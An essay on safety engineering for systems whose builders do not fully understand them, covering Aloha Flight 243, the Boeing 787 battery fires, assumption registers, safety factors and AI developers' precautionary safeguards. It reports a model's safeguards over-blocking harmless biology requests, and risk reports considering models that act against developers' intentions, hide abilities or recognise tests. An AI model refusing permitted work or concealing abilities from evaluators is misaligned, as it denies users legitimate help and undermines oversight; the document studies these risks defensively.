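# Safety engineering practices for systems whose builders do not fully understand their behaviour

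## What it means to build a system without fully understanding it

Safety engineering aims to keep designed objects from killing or injuring people or doing other serious harm. Much of it deals with dangers that designers can name and measure, such as the load on a beam or the failure rate of a pump. It is harder for new aircraft, new drugs, deep excavations, large software services and AI models, which all go into use before their builders can predict every way they might fail. If builders waited for complete understanding, they would never release anything. Engineers in these fields have arrived at broadly similar practices. They write down what they do not know, add margins, work out what their tests can show, release in stages, monitor the system, stop it when it goes wrong, and give somebody the power to refuse a release.

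### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

A roulette player faces risk in the strict sense because she knows every outcome and its probability. Someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty because he can imagine how either evening might go but doesn't know the probabilities. Both examples come from *Safe Design*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006). People face ignorance when they haven't thought of some of the possible outcomes. For example, a family that has never heard that old paint can contain lead might sand it off a nursery wall without considering the danger at all. Hansson treats ignorance as a kind of uncertainty, but it helps to separate them because people can collect data only on outcomes they have thought of.

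Outside casinos, the probabilities that bear on a decision are rarely all known, so engineers who treat them as known are choosing to simplify. An engineer may have a reliable estimate of a component's failure rate and still not know whether it holds in a new machine. People also change their behaviour in response to a design. Hansson notes that some drivers with better brakes drive faster or brake later.

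A danger can be missing from an analysis, like the lead in the paint, or listed with far too low a probability. The designers of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan planned for tsunamis, but they based the maximum wave height on a mistaken belief about how large offshore earthquakes could be, and the tsunami of 2011 overwhelmed the flood defences. A reviewer can challenge a listed estimate but has nothing to challenge when the danger is missing from the analysis.

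Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method of calculating danger, starts from a list of accident scenarios, each usually a chain of events. Analysts estimate the probability of each scenario and add up the results. If a pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails to start one time in 1,000, the plant should lose both about once in 100,000 years, provided that the two failures are independent. A scenario that nobody listed adds zero to the total. The estimates for listed scenarios can also be wrong, because rare extremes matter most and have the least data. Hansson points out that test results on a material often fit two different probability curves equally well, and that these curves can differ enormously in their tails.

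Such a calculation often serves as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that requires evidence and reasoning to support each safety claim. A critic can then see which test supports which claim. But a safety case can still rest on weak evidence. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people unfounded assurance.

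### Why careful builders still miss things

Better management can close gaps in knowledge that come from haste or poor training, but other gaps remain even under good management. Some of these gaps arise from interactions between parts that each fail in ordinary ways. The sociologist Charles Perrow's model case, in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which John Downer retells in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. The backup valves were closed when they should have been open, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the indicator light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its own light misled the operators about its position.

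None of these faults would have surprised an engineer, but a plant with millions of parts allows billions of combinations of faults. Even though each disastrous combination is very unlikely, one will probably occur eventually. Perrow thought the danger was greatest where parts interact in many unfamiliar ways and events follow one another too fast for anyone to intervene. In *Safer Complex Systems* (2021), McDermid, Burton and colleagues judge that complexity is now outgrowing engineers' methods for managing it, though they also found industries where long effort had lowered accident rates and kept them low.

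Engineers can also lack experience with a design that is simple. An aircraft panel made of a new composite material has few, if any, hidden interactions, but engineers know less about how it ages than they do about aluminium, which has been in service for decades. Downer therefore expects more surprises from the composite. Scaling up carries the same danger, because a formula that fits small structures or short service lives may leave out an effect that matters only in larger or older ones.

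Testing is meant to fill these gaps and often does, but testers cannot reproduce every feature of the world and must choose which to include. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) describes a German company that altered a common bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added the leftover sludge, which contained live bacteria, to soil where wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. One of the researchers, Elaine Ingham, later testified that the US Environmental Protection Agency had run its initial tests in sterile soil, which contains none of the organisms that the bacterium had disturbed. Her testimony drew fierce criticism, and she withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. How close anyone came to a disaster is still disputed. The test was weak either way, because whoever chose sterile soil had assumed that soil life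 was irrelevant, and no result from that test could have corrected the assumption.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is an aircraft whose design had passed its tests. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines had just reached 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, and the pilots landed the damaged aircraft on Maui.

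Boeing had expected the skin to crack eventually and had designed for it. Straps divided the skin into panels about ten inches square. A crack that met a strap was supposed to change direction, so that the skin would flap open around a single panel and release the cabin pressure in a controlled way. The design also allowed for a 40-inch tear across two panels, roughly the worst that engineers expected from a broken engine blade. Boeing drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. In a separate test, engineers pressurised and depressurised a half-section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal of 75,000, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, which exceeded the goal but was far fewer than the test had covered.

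The test section had not been through nineteen years of service, much of it in salt air, and it had no badly glued joint. On early 737s, an adhesive was meant to carry the pressure load where two sheets of skin overlapped, but it sometimes bonded poorly or not at all. Moisture got in and corroded the metal, which forced the sheets further apart. The load passed to the rivets, and small cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed that none could grow from invisible to 40 inches between two inspections. On Flight 243, a row of them quickly joined into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

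The belief in safe tearing also weakened the inspections. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accident study *Boeing 737-200*, the special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin, on the reasoning that a flapping panel would be obvious to everybody. Tests and the fleet's record had both seemed to confirm this.

Downer calls such an event an epistemic accident, in which an assumption about a technology proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He argues that some accidents result from false beliefs about how a system works. Since even the best-founded beliefs of this kind are somewhat uncertain, some accidents will follow from beliefs that no reasonable engineer would have rejected at the time. Such accidents also tend to repeat. The exact coincidence at Three Mile Island might never recur, but a false belief about a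 fuselage applies to every aircraft of the same design until somebody discovers the mistake. Two Comet airliners broke up in flight within three months of each other in 1954, most likely from the same cause.

Accident investigators and engineers can reasonably reply that the signs at Aloha were visible. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. In a letter to the airline, the NTSB (1989) listed what Aloha already knew. Boeing had issued a bulletin on inspecting these joints in 1972 and raised it to an alert in 1987. Aloha had found a 7.5-inch crack at the same joint on another 737. Its aircraft flew in a corrosive climate and made about three flights for every hour in the air, twice the rate Boeing had assumed in its maintenance planning.

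The inspections themselves were poor. When inspectors examined a different joint on the accident aircraft in November 1987, it contained cracks between 0.09 and 0.13 inches long. Their equipment could reliably find anything over 0.08 inches, but they either missed these cracks or never used the equipment to check for them. The inspector who found other cracks in that joint had received two hours of formal training in the method. On the day of the accident, a passenger saw a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but did not tell the crew.

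The airline was not solely responsible for the failure. The FAA had ordered inspections of only one pair of joints, although Boeing's bulletin also covered the one that later gave way. The safety board found that Aloha's pilots and line mechanics had come to accept signs of corrosion as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually stop treating a warning sign as a warning because earlier occurrences did no harm. In a thread on Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster*, a commenter on the maritime forum gCaptain objected more bluntly that nobody had asked what would happen if glue already known to be unreliable failed to hold. He considered this an ordinary gap in analysis and testing rather than a new category of accident.

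This objection to Aloha as a pure example seems right, but it weakens the general argument less. The FAA says the joint's history was widely known but its implications "were not fully understood", and people who believed that a torn panel would vent safely had less reason to be alarmed by what they saw. Downer offers Aloha as an illustration and accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable. He shows that epistemic accidents must exist, but not how common they are, and he has no simple rule for telling them from negligence. A company that calls its failure an epistemic accident therefore still has to show that its belief was well founded and that it followed up the evidence against it.

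### Four principles and a ship without lifeboats

If some dangers will escape every analysis, at least part of the protection has to work without one. Hansson identifies four principles that recur across engineering:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder uses fireproof material, for example, where the alternative is to use a flammable one and keep it cool.
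- Safety factors make a structure stronger than the expected load requires, which also gives some protection against errors in the theory behind the calculation.
- Self-shutdown, which Hansson calls negative feedback, brings a system to a safe state when a device fails or the operator loses control. A boiler's safety valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and a train stops when the driver lets go of the dead man's handle.
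- Independent barriers stand one behind another, so that the second is intact when the first has failed. The early ones prevent an accident, later ones limit the harm, and rescue comes last.

Sweden's plan for nuclear waste applies the last principle. Copper canisters hold the waste, a layer of clay surrounds each canister, and both sit deep in rock chosen to slow any leak. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk assessment, the project doesn't need all of these barriers. Hansson defends keeping them all because the clay would still be in place if the copper failed for a reason nobody had included in the calculation.

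The hardest requirement is that the barriers be independent. On the early 737s, the straps were meant to stop the damage if the glued joint failed, but reports of straps coming unstuck had begun in 1974. Bond failure could both start the damage and disable the straps.

The *Titanic* had a hull divided into sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Its owners thought it unsinkable and provided lifeboats for only about half the people on board. Hansson asks whether a naval engineer should leave out the lifeboats if a shipbuilder now had a convincing plan for a ship that really was unsinkable. In this example, a risk assessment gives an extremely low probability of sinking, and economists calculate that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The same money would save far more people elsewhere.

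Hansson thinks a ship should carry lifeboats even if their calculated cost is 1,000 million dollars per life saved, because the calculation may be wrong and leaving them out would then be catastrophic. The cost per life saved is the price of the lifeboats divided by the number of people they would save and by the probability of sinking. If the estimated probability is a thousand times too low, the true figure is one million dollars. The economic case against lifeboats therefore depends on an estimate whose possible error is a reason to carry them. But the argument has no stopping point, since someone could defend a second or third set of lifeboats in the same way. It is most persuasive for a barrier that costs little compared with the disaster and would work even if the analysis were mistaken.

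### Why AI models are a strong case

Developers of a modern AI model set up a network with a vast number of adjustable values, and a training process changes those values little by little until the outputs match examples or earn high scores. The final values determine the model's behaviour. Nobody writes the rules by which it answers a question, whereas aircraft designers choose the shape and material of every part.

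Safety engineers usually start with a specification to check the product against. In machine learning, the National Academies describe the data as taking the place of that specification, which is therefore always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every possible input. A model may also learn something its developers never intended. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as a sign of a bear. In 2025 the Academies found that methods for mathematically proving a network's properties did not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing, with all the assumptions that testing involves.

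The same difficulty affects the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, states that how these models gain abilities and why they behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). More than a hundred experts contributed to the report.

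Developers can inspect every value in their own models, but they struggle to turn those values into an account of what the model will do. Research on this problem is called interpretability. By September 2026, every leading developer had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists several remaining difficulties. Researchers may find a mechanism inside a model and be unable to tell whether it is the whole explanation or one of several working together. Behaviour that unfolds over a long stretch of text is especially hard to trace. Confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control, and a change that steers one model may fail on another. The review describes these as open problems with no fundamental barrier to solving them.

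The practical benefit of understanding a system would be predicting its failures before they happen. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that standard evaluations can detect that a model fails but cannot explain why. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests using a model's internal signals to predict where it will fail, then building tests aimed at those weak points. Structural engineers do something comparable when they work out from a drawing where a beam will break. For large AI models, this approach was still a proposal in May 2026.

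## Writing down what is not known

Builders who cannot predict how a system will fail can still write down the assumptions they rely on, such as that a fault in one part will not spread to the next. An assumption register is a running list of these assumptions, and it is worth keeping only if its entries can change a design, a test or a release date.

### What goes into an assumption register

An entry starts with the assumption, worded so that a test could prove it wrong. For example, an engineer can test "A short circuit in one cell will not overheat the next cell", but "The battery is safe" is too vague.

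The entry then gives the evidence and the conditions under which it was collected. A result from a cool laboratory may not hold in a hot equipment bay, and a reader can spot the mismatch only if the entry gives both temperatures.

The entry then states what would fail if the assumption were false, which determines how much evidence is enough. A supplier's assurance may be enough if the failure would only delay a flight, but if it could start a fire in the air, engineers need much stronger evidence or a design that stays safe without the assumption.

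The fourth part is a sign that the assumption is failing, preferably one observable before anyone gets hurt. The last part is a named owner who looks for that sign and has the authority to act on it. When a supplier makes the component, the owner also needs the supplier's test results and service records.

Aviation already had similar guidance when Boeing was developing the 787. ARP 4754, an industry guideline from 1996, tells engineers to state their assumptions explicitly, pass them on to the people affected and justify them with data. Where a wrong assumption could seriously reduce safety, it suggests showing that the design would limit the resulting harm. Both recommendations are relevant to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the report by US accident investigators (the NTSB) on a 787 whose battery caught fire.

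### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston after the passengers had left. A mechanic opened an equipment bay and found two flames at the front of a battery case. The aircraft had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, which made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet.

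Each battery had eight lithium-ion cells. In Boston, one cell short-circuited internally and went into thermal runaway, in which heat drives chemical reactions that release still more heat. The runaway spread to the other seven. Boeing's safety assessment had considered an internal short circuit, but on the assumption that only the affected cell would release gas and smoke, with no fire. Boeing had most of the material for a register entry on this before the aircraft's certification in 2011:

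| Part of the entry | What Boeing could have written |
|---|---|
| Assumption | If one cell short-circuits internally, it may vent smoke, but it will not start a fire or set off its neighbours. |
| Evidence | One test in November 2006. A nail driven into a cell of a preproduction battery made it vent. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent. |
| What fails if it is false | All eight cells may overheat, leak flammable liquid and burn. Boeing classes venting with fire as catastrophic. |
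| Sign that it is failing | A second cell vents in a repeat of the test, or any cell vents in service. |
| Owner | The Boeing engineer responsible for the electrical safety assessment, with access to data from Thales, which designed the power subsystem, and GS Yuasa, which made the battery. |

The weakness is in the evidence row. GS Yuasa ran the nail test at about 10 to 15°C, the temperature of an equipment bay on a typical flight, although the battery was permitted to reach 70°C. The battery case was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft, and the design changed after the test. After the fires, the NTSB and the testing company UL drove a nail into a battery at 70°C, and thermal runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran nail tests on three batteries. The runaway spread in the two with grounded cases, one of them at only 30°C, but not in the ungrounded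 one.

Boeing also predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. The estimate came from some 14,000 similar cells that GS Yuasa had made for industrial use, none of which had failed. The NTSB accepted the method as normal practice for parts that work under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison of industrial and aircraft use. Industrial cells, for instance, do not go through repeated changes of altitude.

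When the second battery failed, the 787 fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. Boeing's predicted rate implied about 0.005 ventings in that time. If ventings happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to reject Boeing's figure. The chance of even one venting was only about one in 200, so an owner watching for ventings would have had good reason to distrust the estimate after the first one, in Boston.

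A month after the Boston fire, the NTSB's chairman told reporters that several assumptions behind the battery's certification had proved incorrect, according to AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013). In its final report, the NTSB found that Boeing's assessment had neither stated nor justified the assumption about neighbouring cells, and had not considered what would follow if it were wrong. Boeing had said it was using draft FAA guidance under which, if engineers cannot fully justify a critical assumption, "extra conservatism should be built into either the analysis or the design". Boeing's reviewers and the FAA's engineers both missed these omissions. The NTSB thought that if Boeing had included a spreading runaway in its analysis, the reviewers would probably have demanded more tests or a battery installation that could survive one.

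Boeing's representative testified that the testing was state of the art and that runaway had not spread in any test, including one in 2009 in which a charging error made a cell vent. The NTSB replied that the 2009 test was not designed to examine whether runaway would spread, and that none of the formal qualification tests had driven a cell into runaway.

On a safety mailing list, the engineer Matthew Squair connected the case with Downer's idea of an epistemic accident (Squair (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*). The connection is reasonable, but Boeing's belief had much weaker support than the belief in safe tearing that proved wrong at Aloha. A few more nail tests in realistic conditions would probably have shown that Boeing was wrong.

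### Rules that attach a consequence to ignorance

A company can fill in a register and then ignore it. A humility requirement makes that harder because builders must state what they do not know and face a consequence, such as a stricter safeguard or a limit on use.

When a new aircraft has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions, which are extra safety requirements for that design. In 2004, Boeing told the agency that it intended to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The FAA noted that aviation had little experience with them and that makers of phones and electric cars had run into safety problems. In 2007, it issued nine conditions for the 787. One required a design that would prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

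The FAA had therefore identified the danger six years before the fires. According to the NTSB, the failure was in the process of showing compliance. No document linked each condition to the assumptions behind it, the resulting design requirements and the tests that would check them. A reviewer who used such a document to trace the condition on runaway would probably have noticed that no certification test put a cell into runaway. The NTSB recommended that the FAA teach its engineers to trace these links and require applicants to discuss their key assumptions at planning meetings.

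Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation limits the reliability that can be claimed for a safety system. Its safety assessment principles address common-cause failure, in which one flaw disables several supposedly separate parts. Software is especially exposed to this because computers running the same program all contain the same mistakes. Under the principles, a claim for even a simple system should generally be no better than one failure per 100,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. For complex or novel systems, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Inspectors treat claims better than one in 10,000 for a single computer-based system with great caution.

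The cap affects the design of the plant. Suppose a reactor needs protection that fails no more than once in 10 million demands. If the designers can claim only one failure in 10,000 demands for the software, they have to add a second system that fails no more than once in 1,000, and show that the two will not fail together. During the British review of the EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, the designers lowered their claims for the computer systems and added a backup that does not use computers.

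The regulator can apply the cap without knowing what is wrong with a program, so the cap is useful against mistakes that nobody has found. A software team could fairly complain that the cap is a judgement and that excellent work earns no credit beyond it. Some risk analysts also try to account for unknown problems, by adding a numerical allowance for unlisted failures.

Self-driving systems can cause harm even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and the system may still fail to distinguish a pale lorry from the sky. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards. Engineers classify driving scenarios as safe or unsafe, and as known or unknown. They reduce the known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive. They look for unknown ones through long road trials, randomly varied simulations and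 monitoring after release, so that they can fix those too.

Before release, the developer therefore has to show good results on the known scenarios and argue that the remaining risk from undiscovered ones is acceptably low. Nobody can count undiscovered scenarios, so that argument depends on how well the developer has searched for them. If the developer is still finding new kinds of problems in the latest weeks of driving, many more probably remain.

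A vehicle could in principle detect that it has encountered something new. The National Academies expect systems on public roads to encounter unfamiliar objects even in the conditions they were designed for, and say the systems must detect these objects. But a neural network tends to learn only the features it needs to tell its training examples apart, so if a new object differs from them in some other way, the network may treat it as familiar. When a vision system is uncertain about an object ahead, the Academies suggest that the car slow down and approach until it has a clearer view.

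Safety engineers can also record doubts about their own arguments. In eliminative argumentation, a method from the Software Engineering Institute, they list reasons why a claim might be wrong, called defeaters, and keep each one open until somebody answers it with evidence. For example, the claim that a 787 battery fault stays in one cell could be wrong because cells run hotter in service than in the test, because the test record is inaccurate, or because the battery tested does not represent all the others. If nobody can answer a defeater, the builders have to change the design, restrict its use or accept the doubt openly.

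The AI developer Anthropic has begun to publish arguments in a similar form. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims about the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions, then lists ways the assessment could be wrong. For example, the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or may recognise tests more often. One claim is that the company's list of routes to harm is sufficient, which is particularly hard to support. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm of this kind as low, up from very low. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

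### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In 2025, two AI companies adopted stricter safeguards because they could not show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. Anthropic did so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the policy required safeguards called ASL-3 for any model that reached this threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. This gives a developer a reason to test well, because poor tests could leave it applying safeguards that a model does not need.

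Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to trigger the rule. Anthropic had run a trial in which groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only ordinary internet resources scored 25% on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

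By that measure, Claude Opus 4 had passed. But the groups were small, and Anthropic reported both averages with a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true average without the model had been 20%, the multiple would have been 3.15. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. The model scored 83% and 72% on two long virology exercises, where a score above 80% would be evidence of the dangerous ability and one below 50% would be evidence against it. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Outside specialists found substantially greater risk in some steps towards a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Ho and Berg asked whether such tests measure the real danger at all in *Do the biorisk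 evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic said it was not sure how the help measured in its tests would translate into real-world help.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the same reasoning in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, saying the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. The safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and separate AI models that check inputs and outputs and block material useful for biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company also acted early to practise running the protections before they became necessary. It kept the option of withdrawing them if later tests showed that the model fell below the threshold.

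OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was meaningfully helping a novice to cause severe biological harm. *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this threshold. But earlier models were already close to it, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past it. This is a sensible precaution when a developer compares each model mainly with the one before.

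The test results were mixed here too. The outside group SecureBio chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They saw substantial potential to help people with some laboratory experience, but also mistakes that could set such people back by months. OpenAI treated all the scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might reveal more ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports that the company gave its next major model the same precautionary "High" rating.

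By late 2026, Anthropic no longer used uncertainty to justify the original safeguards. In February it rewrote its policy to put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its system cards. In July it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and applied ASL-3 protections. In September it judged outright that Claude Mythos 5.1 had this ability. Fable 5.1, the version for general release, is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

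The doubt was now about a higher threshold, which concerns help with developing new weapons. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the conclusion depended mostly on people's assessments of how the model performed in expert and non-expert trials. Unlike uncertainty about the lower threshold in 2025, uncertainty about the higher one did not lead to stricter safeguards at that release.

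Anthropic (2026) met a similar problem with a threshold for automating AI research. In a February note, the company said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the model's sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

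Precautions can also hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Fable 5 still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The general-release model still had biology safeguards in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a version with fewer restrictions for vetted organisations.

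### Where lists of unknowns fail

For the 787, Boeing and its suppliers had analysed failure modes, classified hazards, drawn fault trees and agreed a certification plan with the FAA, but the assumption that mattered most appeared in none of these documents. A register could easily have become another such document, since people can fill it with trivial entries, copy old evidence into new projects, or close an entry to meet a deadline.

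A register is probably a formality if none of its entries has ever delayed or changed anything. Somebody judging one should therefore start with the entry whose failure would do the most harm and ask what the builders did differently because of it, such as running another test, adding a barrier or restricting the system's use. If they did nothing, they need evidence strong enough to justify that, from conditions like those in service. The entry's owner should also be able to say when they last looked for the warning sign and what they would do if they saw it.

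Even an honest list leaves out problems its writers have not imagined. When the NTSB and UL repeatedly simulated the heavy current needed to start the aircraft's auxiliary engine, a riveted joint in one cell overheated and melted some of the material separating the electrodes. The battery's temperature sensors were elsewhere and recorded a lower temperature. Boeing had set a limit on electrical resistance for new joints, but this one had worked normally in earlier starts and deteriorated with use. Its resistance eventually exceeded 2,000 times that of the same joint in a cell from another battery. A careful engineer writing a register in 2009 might well have left out this kind of deterioration.

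Before the 787 returned to service in April 2013, Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing designed the enclosure to contain a thermal runaway in all eight cells, whether the cause is a worn joint, a manufacturing defect or something nobody has identified.

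## Adding a margin to quantities that can be measured

Like the 787's battery enclosure, extra strength can protect against faults that nobody has identified. Engineers measure it with the safety factor, which is the load a part can bear divided by the load expected in use. In *Factors of safety*, a structural engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang (2025) gives the example of a one-inch wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds. If it carries 20,000 pounds, its safety factor is just over 5. A rope has basically one way to fail, but a beam can bend permanently, buckle or tear at its bolts, so engineers calculate a separate factor for each type of failure.

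Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but numerical safety factors are much newer. According to Hansson, the earliest recorded use of the term is in an 1858 manual by the engineer W. J. M. Rankine. In the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension.

A safety margin is usually a difference, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft in the air. Aerospace engineers use "margin of safety" in another sense. Larsen and Raju's *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach* defines it as the strength left over once a part has met its required factor. If the expected load is 100 and the required factor is 1.5, the part must bear 150. A part that can bear 165 has a margin of 0.1, because 165 is 10% more than 150. A part with a margin of zero exactly meets the requirement.

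### What the extra strength is for

Structural engineers usually give five reasons for a safety factor. Loads may be higher than expected, the material may be weaker, the theory of how the part fails may be imperfect, the part may fail in a way nobody knows about, and somebody may make a mistake. Engineers can record loads and test samples of material, so they can usually put probabilities on the first two. The other three are errors in the theory or in its use. Hansson doubts that a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

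Specialists at NASA disagree about how much of this list a factor of safety should cover. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reserve it for loads above the design limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts at the thin end of the manufacturing tolerance. They exclude errors in analysis, poor design, variation in materials and manufacturing mistakes. They regard it as luck if the spare strength saves a part with misdrilled holes. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), in *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, include ordinary variation in materials and uncertainty in the analysis, but exclude uncertainty about external loads and poorly understood ways of failing.

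Extra metal resists a high load or makes up for a weak part whatever the cause, so this is mainly a disagreement about what engineers may count on. If the analyst relies on the safety factor to make up for a rough model, and the factory relies on it to make up for a thin plate, both are counting on the same extra strength. Design reviewers should therefore ask what each team assumes the factor will cover.

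Loads on aircraft sometimes exceed the design limit. In 1979 a Boeing 727 carrying 89 people fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds over Michigan. The crew landed it badly damaged, and no one died. In 1966 turbulence over the Japanese city of Gotemba broke up a Boeing 707. Investigators estimated that the gusts were considerably above its design limit.

### From a factor to a probability of failure

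A factor of 2 does not correspond to any fixed probability of failure, because loads and strengths vary. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, derives the connection for the simplest case, in which load and strength are independent and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Subtracting the load from the strength gives another bell curve. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The part fails when the result is below zero. The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between zero and the mean:

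index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(strength deviation² + load deviation²)

A higher index means a lower probability of failure. The table gives three cases with a mean load of 100.

| Case | Mean strength | Load deviation | Strength deviation | Index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design as calculated | 200 | 20 | 20 | 3.54 | 0.0002 |
| More variable material | 200 | 20 | 40 | 2.24 | 0.013 |
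| Theory overstated the strength | 140 | 20 | 20 | 1.41 | 0.08 |

With the more variable material, the factor is still 2 but the part fails about 60 times as often. An engineer could restore the original probability with a stronger part, but if the deviation stayed at 20% of the mean, the mean strength would have to rise from 200 to 373. Better quality control might well be cheaper. Elishakoff also shows that if strength varies too much, no factor is large enough to meet the target. At a deviation of 30% of the mean, the index stays below 3.33 however strong the part is. This limit arises partly because the bell curve gives some probability to strengths below zero, but reducing variation is still good advice.

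In the third case, the engineer's calculation still gives a failure probability of 0.0002, and nothing in it reveals the mistake. The real factor is 1.4. The original factor of 2 was still useful, because the part holds about 92 times in 100. With a design factor of 1.5, the same error would have left a mean strength of 105 and a failure probability of about 0.43.

### Choosing the number

Engineers usually start from the factor in a code or standard, which its writers based mostly on experience. But a long record without collapses is weaker evidence for a factor than it seems. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and since most structures never collapse, their real reserves of strength are generally unknown. Some of that reserve may come from the models used in codes rather than from the factor. TUM's *Structural design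 code of the 21th century* calls this "hidden safety", which arises because codes use simple models and often simplify on the cautious side. An engineer who switches to a more exact computer model and keeps the old factor may remove some of this reserve without noticing.

Raju and colleagues adjust the safety factor for a particular part according to whether the load is steady or repeated, how much materials and workmanship vary, how good the analysis is, whether anyone will test the part, and whether its failure would be catastrophic. More uncertainty or worse consequences require a larger factor.

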